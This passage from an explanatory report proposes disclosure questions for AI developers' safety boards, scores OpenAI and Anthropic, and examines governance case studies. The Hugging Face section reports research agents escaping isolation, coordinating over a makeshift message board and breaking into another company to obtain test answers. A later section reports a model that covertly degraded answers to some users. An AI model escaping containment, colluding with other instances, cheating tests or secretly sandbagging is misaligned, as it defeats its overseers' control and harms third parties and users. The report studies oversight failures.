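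Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) proposes a permanent channel of this kind. Internal auditors would examine whether the company's risk management works and report directly to the board, and employees could bring concerns to them. Schuett acknowledges that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the function depends on finding people who can recognize bad practices in a field where few practices are settled.

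Staff may have a channel but be too afraid to use it. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired, published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the company's Safety and Security Committee and two other internal bodies. They wrote that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, an outsider would learn more from how often staff use the channel than from knowing it exists.

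The company should report how many times members met staff without managers present and how many concerns reached members directly. Exact small numbers might identify someone, so the company can reasonably report "fewer than five" instead.

### 9. Does pay depend on safety?

In the study of British companies by Elbardan, Awuah and Konadu, specific climate targets in executives' pay were associated with lower emissions, while general sustainability targets were not. An AI developer should likewise state the safety target, how much money depends on it, who decides whether the executive met it, and what the company paid, rather than saying only that safety is a factor in its performance reviews.

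A bonus for having few reported incidents rewards managers for not reporting them. Tying the bonus to the share of safety tests that staff finished before a launch, or to how quickly they fixed known weaknesses, would be less risky.

Bonuses may also be too small to matter, so the answer has to include shareholdings. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reports, each Anthropic co-founder's stake would be worth about $21 billion, or about $4 billion after the donations they have pledged. A 1% move in the share price would then change the value of the remaining stake by about $42 million, more than twice Dario Amodei's pay for 2025. The founders won't necessarily put the share price first, but a paragraph only about bonuses would miss most of their financial incentives.

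### 10. What changed this year, and why?

The company should list each change to the body's members, powers, staff and safety framework, with the date, the person or group that approved it and the reason. For changes to the framework, it should show the old wording next to the new.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a reasonable adaptation from a retreat. A phrase like "updated to reflect evolving best practice" could describe either, and comparing versions is especially hard when a company rewrites the whole document at once.

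Without such a list, even simple facts get reported inconsistently. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined Anthropic's trust in June according to Lichtenberg and in July according to Kahn, in two Fortune articles published five days apart. The difference hardly matters by itself, but it would if the trust had considered a release between those dates.

### A scale of 0, 1 and 2

A simple scale is enough to compare answers:

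- 0 means that the company has published no answer, or only boilerplate. Google DeepMind's reference to unnamed "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would score 0 on the first question.
- 1 means that the answer is specific about part of the question.
- 2 means that the answer covers the main parts of the question in enough detail for someone with access to the records to prove it wrong.

The scale measures disclosure. A company could score 2 by announcing that its chief executive decides everything alone.

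The scores in the table are this reference's own, based on the companies' public documents and published accounts of them as of early December 2026. Scores that depend on Anthropic's safety policy use version 2.2, which SaferAI graded, so the current version may deserve different scores. A 0 means that an answer appears nowhere in a company's publications. Establishing that takes an exhaustive search, so a dash marks any question that the evidence here doesn't settle.

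| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Final say | 1: The chief executive or a delegate approves releases, and the directors' committee can reverse them. Approval of training and internal use is vaguer | 1: The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided, though it was unclear whether the officer was also meant to be a check |
| 2. Veto and overruling | 2: The committee can halt a release, and two attorneys general can enforce that power | 1: The trust has no say over daily management, and Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule it. The safety and risk committee's power over releases is unclear |
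| 3. Appointment and interests | 1: The foundation appoints and removes the business's directors. The committee members' own financial interests are harder to establish | 2: Anthropic sets out who elects which directors, and the founders' votes and shares are public |
| 4. Competence | 1: Two members have long public records in AI research, but a record isn't an assessment of the committee | 1: The members' careers are public, with the same limitation |
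| 5. Documents and notice | 1: The framework names the reports, but the committee's review need not come before launch | 1: The board and the trust were to get named reports, the trust before release, though "before" could mean an hour |
| 6. Meetings and outcomes | 1: OpenAI announced that it had held back a model, which is one outcome rather than a record of the year | – |
| 7. Managers | 1: The structure is public, but the fate of the preparedness team is in dispute | 1: Anthropic published the officer's name and duties, but not clearly whether the officer decides or checks |
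| 8. Direct access | – | 1: Staff could take complaints about the officer to the directors. Access to outside evaluators is unclear |
| 9. Pay | – | 1: The chief executive's pay and the founders' shares are public, but any link to safety is unclear |
| 10. Changes | 1: New members and frameworks are public, but readers have to piece the year together | 1: The same applies, although the prospectus collects the changes to voting rights |

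Some of these scores are close calls. A stricter scorer could take a point from OpenAI on the second question, because the foundation's full board might be able to overrule the committee. OpenAI gets 2 here because it would presumably break its agreements with the attorneys general if it abolished the committee or ignored its veto.

Fifteen of the seventeen scores are 1, so the scale barely separates the two companies, and the reasons for the scores are more useful than the scores themselves. SaferAI set a good example in its review by publishing a score, quotations, reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of its 780 combinations of company and criterion.

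Splitting each question into yes-or-no parts would distinguish companies better and leave less to the scorer's judgment. Climate Action 100+, an investor group, already does this in its *Net Zero Company Benchmark* (2026), which breaks ten indicators into sub-indicators and then into yes-or-no metrics. It assigns different indicators to different outside organizations. The fifth question might be split into whether the company names the documents, whether it identifies who wrote them, and whether it states the shortest notice. Two people should score each company separately and publish their disagreements.

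Adding up the ten scores would be a mistake, because a 2 on pay could then make up for a 0 on who has the final say.

Scoring also invites the kind of ritual compliance seen in climate reporting, because once a company earns a 2, others can copy its wording. The questions about notice, outcomes and changes should be the hardest to answer this way because the correct answers change each year. Scorers can also replace a question with a harder one when every company gets full marks. Some copying would be welcome, though, such as when a company copies a rule that its committee gets nine days' notice and then has to follow it.

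### Delay, confidential filing and outside checks

Some answers are too sensitive to publish immediately. If a committee stops a model because testers found a serious weakness, announcing it that week might alert attackers to a flaw that other companies' models share. The company could disclose the decision immediately and the reason six months later. The SEC's cybersecurity rule is a precedent. It gives a company four business days to report an incident once it decides that the incident is material, but allows a delay when the US attorney general finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. It is important that somebody outside the company approves the delay, because a developer that could postpone its own bad news would probably find reasons to do so.

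Confidential filing, which the European code already uses, suits information that may never be safe to publish, such as the contents of the test reports. Outsiders can't correct a filing they never see, but if the company published a list of what it filed and when, they could at least ask the regulator whether it had read the filings. Names, powers, dates and outcomes should stay public.

Neither arrangement shows whether the answers are true. Companies routinely pay accountants to check their sustainability figures, and an accountant could check much of this disclosure too without knowing anything about AI. For every release in a year, the accountant would compare three records:

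1. the system log showing when the committee received the test reports
2. the minutes showing when it decided, and on what conditions
3. the time at which customers first got the model

If the company claims nine days' notice but the log shows two, the accountant reports the difference. Accountants call this an agreed-upon procedures engagement. They carry out a fixed list of checks and publish their findings without giving an overall opinion. It is cheaper than a full audit and harder to misread as a certificate of safety. The committee should hire the accountant so that managers don't choose who checks their account of how they are supervised.

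Outsiders can check some disclosures without access to the company's internal records. Climate Action 100+ has an outside group, the Carbon Tracker Initiative, examine whether companies' accounts and their auditors' reports reflect the climate risks they face. The 2026 assessment covers 36 companies. Researchers could similarly compare an AI developer's oversight disclosure with its prospectus, the report it published with each model and the dates on which customers got access. They could easily find, for example, a committee that approved a model two days after its release.

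An accountant can't tell whether the test reports were any good or whether the directors understood them. Judging that takes evaluators with technical knowledge and access to the model, whose work is much more intrusive and expensive. Christiano wrote on joining OpenAI's board that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". Checking the dates and minutes is the cheap part of that verification, and companies could start on it with this year's records.

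## What such a disclosure would have shown in recent cases

An accountant can check whether a company's answers are true, but the questions must also be the right ones. Several episodes at OpenAI and Anthropic provide a rough test of the questions, because enough is now known about each to compare what the company had told the public with what happened internally.

Oversight can fail because the people in charge don't know about a problem, because they know but lack the power to act, or because they have the power and choose not to use it. Disclosure mainly helps with the first of these, since it can't give a board votes it doesn't have or make directors more willing to act. It informs the public directly. It also informs directors indirectly, because a company that must publish how much notice its directors got has a reason to give them some.

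### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, November 2023

In June 2023 Altman told a Bloomberg conference that "the board can fire me" and that this was important. His statement was accurate. OpenAI's website also accurately described the formal structure, in which a nonprofit board controlled the business and most of the board's members were independent and owned no shares.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

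Helen Toner, one of the four OpenAI directors who removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said Altman had not told the directors that he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund, and had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, describes a meeting in late 2022 at which Altman told directors that a safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. According to Hagey, the directors learned of the test because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody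 had mentioned it.

More came out through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In a deposition in October 2025, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had voted for the dismissal, described writing a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors. Much of the material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and Sutskever admitted that some of the memo's information was secondhand. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak.

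OpenAI gives a different account. In March 2024, it published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. According to the summary, the old board had lost trust in Altman but had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, and Altman's conduct did not require dismissal. OpenAI has also said that Altman held the fund only as a temporary arrangement and had no financial interest in it.

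Question 5, on what directors read and how long before a decision, would have revealed the most. If Toner is right, a truthful answer for ChatGPT would have been that directors received no documents and no notice. OpenAI might reply that it saw ChatGPT as a modest research preview rather than a major release, which is why question 1 requires a company to define what counts as a release. Question 3, on financial interests, should have revealed the fund. Question 8, on direct access to staff, would have shown that the directors depended on luck and on colleagues willing to take a risk.

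A chief executive who kept information from the board would have been very unlikely to volunteer any of this, but the directors would have had to approve the disclosure. If a draft had claimed that they reviewed every release before launch, they could have recognized from their own experience that it was wrong.

Answers to the disclosure questions would not have revealed the memo or whether it was fair. Readers also could not have used them to predict the staff revolt, because nobody had tested the board's power before. The company could have disclosed that employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, but few readers would have seen the sale as a limit on the board. Once the directors believed they had the facts, they failed because they lacked power. They also never told employees what Altman was supposed to have done, so employees had little reason to take their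 side.

### The Hugging Face incident, July 2026

In September 2024 OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee with authority to delay launches (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*). The model that did most of the damage in 2026 was one that OpenAI never planned to launch, though a reader of the announcement could reasonably have concluded that directors would be able to keep a dangerous model from reaching the outside world.

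Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how an attack on the company grew out of a test of hacking ability, which OpenAI ran with weaker safeguards than its products have. Many copies of an internal research model worked as separate agents that were supposed to stay isolated from each other and from the internet. They turned a software storage system into a message board, found a way online and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and could read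 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

For judging oversight, the most useful details are the dates and who knew what.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used the message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff, who decided the test could continue |
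| July 5 | OpenAI opened a security incident after the storage system failed | Leaders of the response, who did not know about the message board |
| July 8 | OpenAI had rebuilt the system, and agents got back onto the internet | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | The public, though OpenAI had not yet connected it to its own agents |
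| July 19–20 | Another alert led OpenAI to the agents and then to Hugging Face | OpenAI's security staff |
| July 21 | OpenAI announced its involvement | The public |

Someone at OpenAI saw part of the problem in May, about seven weeks before the company understood it. That observation did not reach the managers who handled the July outage, whereas Blue Bell's listeria results allegedly did reach its managers. Axios reported that OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

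Some OpenAI executives may have had the information and authority to act on a warning about testing, but not the will. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no new security measures followed. The report relies on the employees' accounts and on messages the newspaper saw.

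Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that calling the agents "rogue" draws attention away from management's decisions. They have a point, because OpenAI's August post explains in detail why the agents cheated, but when it came to why the May observation went no further, OpenAI wrote that it was still reviewing its processes.

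Little is publicly known about the directors' role. In its July announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was conducting its review "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee" and regularly briefing the committee on new controls. A week later it added that it would go over the finished review with the committee and with the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of its managers. All of this came after the attack. OpenAI did not say in the announcement when the committee first heard about the agents, or whether the committee had known that such tests ran with reduced safeguards.

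OpenAI then paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It would be useful to know whether the directors ordered these costly steps, approved them or heard about them afterward. In September the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had still not commented publicly on the incidents, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). That article is a weak source because a user uploaded it to a Chinese news portal.

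Question 1 would have been the most useful here, because it covers internal use separately. A full answer would have shown whether the committee had any say over models that OpenAI used only for research. In practice, the decision on June 27 belonged to whoever was on call. That isn't negligent in itself, since no board can approve every test. But directors can decide which kinds of test need a senior person's approval, and turning off some safeguards to test a model that is very capable at hacking seems like a good candidate.

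Question 8 would also have helped. If OpenAI had reported that no safety concerns reached the directors directly in the first half of the year, outsiders might have taken that as good news. The two employees who had written to executives would have known that it did not mean staff had no concerns.

No disclosure would have revealed the message board, because the people who would have written the disclosure didn't know about it. A disclosure wouldn't have included the executives' emails either, but investigators can demand those. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

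### The preparedness team and three dismissals

OpenAI and the *Financial Times* disagree about whether the company disbanded its preparedness team, but their accounts overlap a good deal. The *Financial Times* reported that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for particular risks. An OpenAI spokesperson later told Constantin that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The remaining dispute is mostly over whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

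OpenAI had not previously named the executive in charge of this work. In answering question 7, on the responsible managers, it would have publicly named Jain, and in answering question 10 it would have given the date of any change. Neither answer would show whether the change was good. Specialists inside product teams may have more influence over products, while a single team is more likely to notice a danger that spans several subjects.

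The dismissals are harder to assess. On October 1 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had parted with three safety employees. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the employees had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, and later said it had found a pattern of misconduct. OpenAI did not publish the specifics or link the firings to the Hugging Face incident or to METR, the outside group it had asked to investigate. It called the matter a "breach of trust" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

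The three give different accounts of the reason. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR, said he was told in a meeting, but never in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. Jasmine Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when asked. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the Hugging Face investigation and was negotiating with other companies over keeping AI models' reasoning readable to human monitors. In their letter to the Safety and Security Committee, Korbak and colleagues wrote that board members and senior executives knew about those talks. They also mentioned a rumor about a shared "board-level memo" and said OpenAI had never put that allegation to them.

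They asked OpenAI to write clear rules for working with outside safety groups and to keep Altman's public promise of September 12 to give outside evaluators access like an employee's.

An employer has good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, so answers to the ten questions would not settle who is right. They could show whether the committee heard about the dismissals before they happened, which matters because two of the three had worked on the investigation of an incident whose review the committee was supposed to oversee. For much the same reason, managers at many companies can't remove the head of internal audit without the audit committee's approval. A good answer to question 8 would cover whether the committee similarly protects the people who investigate on its behalf, and whether its members met staff without managers present after the letter arrived.

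### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause, February 2026

Anthropic had called its Responsible Scaling Policy "a public commitment" that it would not build or release a potentially catastrophic model without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On February 24, 2026, it published version 3.0, which dropped that language. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

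The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the board approved the new policy unanimously, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarizes the *TIME* article. The company also had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it is much harder to find out what the trustees advised. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a detailed analysis by Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers the trust's duties under the new policy but not its opinion of the change.

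The trust's directors did not yet hold a majority of the board at the February vote. They first held one on April 14, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. A majority would not have changed the result, because the vote was unanimous.

So the directors knew about the change, had the authority to refuse it, and approved it, and the company published its reasons. People who thought the pledge was the point of the policy can call that a failure of will. Williams and Freund were initially critical too, but came to think that honesty about the constraints was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. Disclosure can't resolve this disagreement, because both sides have the same facts.

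Such a disclosure could have prevented an earlier misunderstanding, though. The first version of the policy, from September 2023, had an escape clause for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, made the clause much broader, allowing Anthropic to lower its protections if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its pledge was binding.

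Under Question 10, a developer would give the old and new wording side by side, with a reason for each change. An honest answer in 2024 would have told readers, sixteen months before version 3.0, that the commitment to pause depended on what competitors did. Some outsiders doubted the commitment even without this disclosure. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that the probability in a prediction market on whether the policy would ever cause a pause started at about a third, fell at each revision, and was about 2% by June 2026.

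Version 3.0 also introduced a requirement that both the board and the trust approve Anthropic's risk report if the company decides to go ahead partly because its model adds little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Under version 3.2, the trust can also demand an outside review of these reports and has to approve the reviewers. As written, these powers go beyond advice, but Anthropic would still need to say, in answer to question 2, whether the release stops if the trustees refuse to approve a report.

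Disclosure would probably not have revealed which alternatives the directors considered or how much weight they gave to money. Anthropic raised $30 billion in the same month. Reporting the decision and the fundraising together would have encouraged readers to connect them, but would not have shown whether the directors did.

### Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026

Version 3.0 also removed the policy's references to cyber operations, which earlier versions had listed as a capability under assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation and guessed that Anthropic no longer expected hacking to cause a catastrophe. Yet in April Anthropic held back a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Readers of the policy would have had little reason to expect that decision.

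Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, so they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. By June, about two hundred organizations had access. On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to the general public and offered another, Mythos 5, to vetted partners (Nolan, 2026).

The trustees reportedly encouraged the restriction. If they did, this is the only one of these cases in which outside oversight may have worked as intended. But "encouraged" fits two quite different stories. In one, managers planned a normal launch and the trustees talked them out of it. In the other, managers had already decided to restrict the model and the trustees agreed. Question 6, on what the body delayed, changed or refused, would tell these apart in a few lines. An invented developer might write:

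> Managers proposed a general release in May. The trustees received the results of the hacking tests three weeks before the decision and advised against the release. The board limited access to selected organizations until our filters could block most attacks.

If managers had proposed the restriction themselves, an honest disclosure would be shorter and less flattering to the trustees. It would still be worth publishing, because trustees who read the test results and agree for good reasons have done their job.

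It is also unclear how hard the decision was. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that customers and investors reward visible restraint, and that limited access to Mythos became a selling point. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in late May, although fast revenue growth must explain a good part of that. Restraint that costs a company little money is weak evidence that the trustees could stop something managers badly wanted. A refusal that delayed a profitable release would be better evidence, provided the length of the delay and the reason were on record.

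Disclosure can sometimes change a company's conduct within days, as it did in June. In the 319-page document that accompanied Fable 5, Anthropic described a safeguard against people using the model to develop a competing frontier system. The model would give such users worse answers without telling them. Researchers found the passage within hours. About a day later, Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible, but kept the restriction. The disclosure had this effect because Anthropic had written the fact down and its customers cared about it. Question 5 covers whether the trustees had seen the passage before the launch.

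On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, and the company suspended both worldwide because it couldn't sort its users by nationality quickly enough. If the company listed this among the year's outcomes only as "access suspended in June," it would seem to have acted out of its own caution rather than in response to a government order. Question 6 therefore has to cover who made each decision, including people outside the company.

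The Mythos decision isn't a sign that Anthropic will stop by itself when the stakes are higher. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that it will accept evaluators inside the company but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

### Picking cases with hindsight

All of these cases became public because someone leaked, sued, resigned, attacked or announced something. The list leaves out any case where a committee quietly stopped a dangerous training run in 2025, or ignored a warning that turned out to be right but no harm followed. There is no way to know how many such cases there are.

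Hindsight also makes the right question look obvious. The alert of June 27 seems an obvious warning to anyone who has read about the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI's on-call staff presumably deal with many alerts that turn out to be harmless, and a company that stopped testing for each one could do little testing. The ten questions also benefit from hindsight. They were written after these events and draw on several of them, so it is unsurprising that they cover what went wrong.

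The choice of companies also skews the picture. OpenAI and Anthropic appear here partly because they publish more than most developers and their employees talk more. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reported. The Hugging Face incident may therefore be better evidence about how the whole industry tests its models than about OpenAI's directors. Outsiders know too little about how Meta's directors responded to write up the same case for Meta.

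A fairer test would fix the questions in advance. Each January, someone could score every large developer, write down which answers look worrying and why, and then compare them with what becomes public during the year. The test would also count false alarms, where a company gave evasive answers but nothing went wrong. With about a dozen developers and only a few known incidents a year, it would take several years to learn much.
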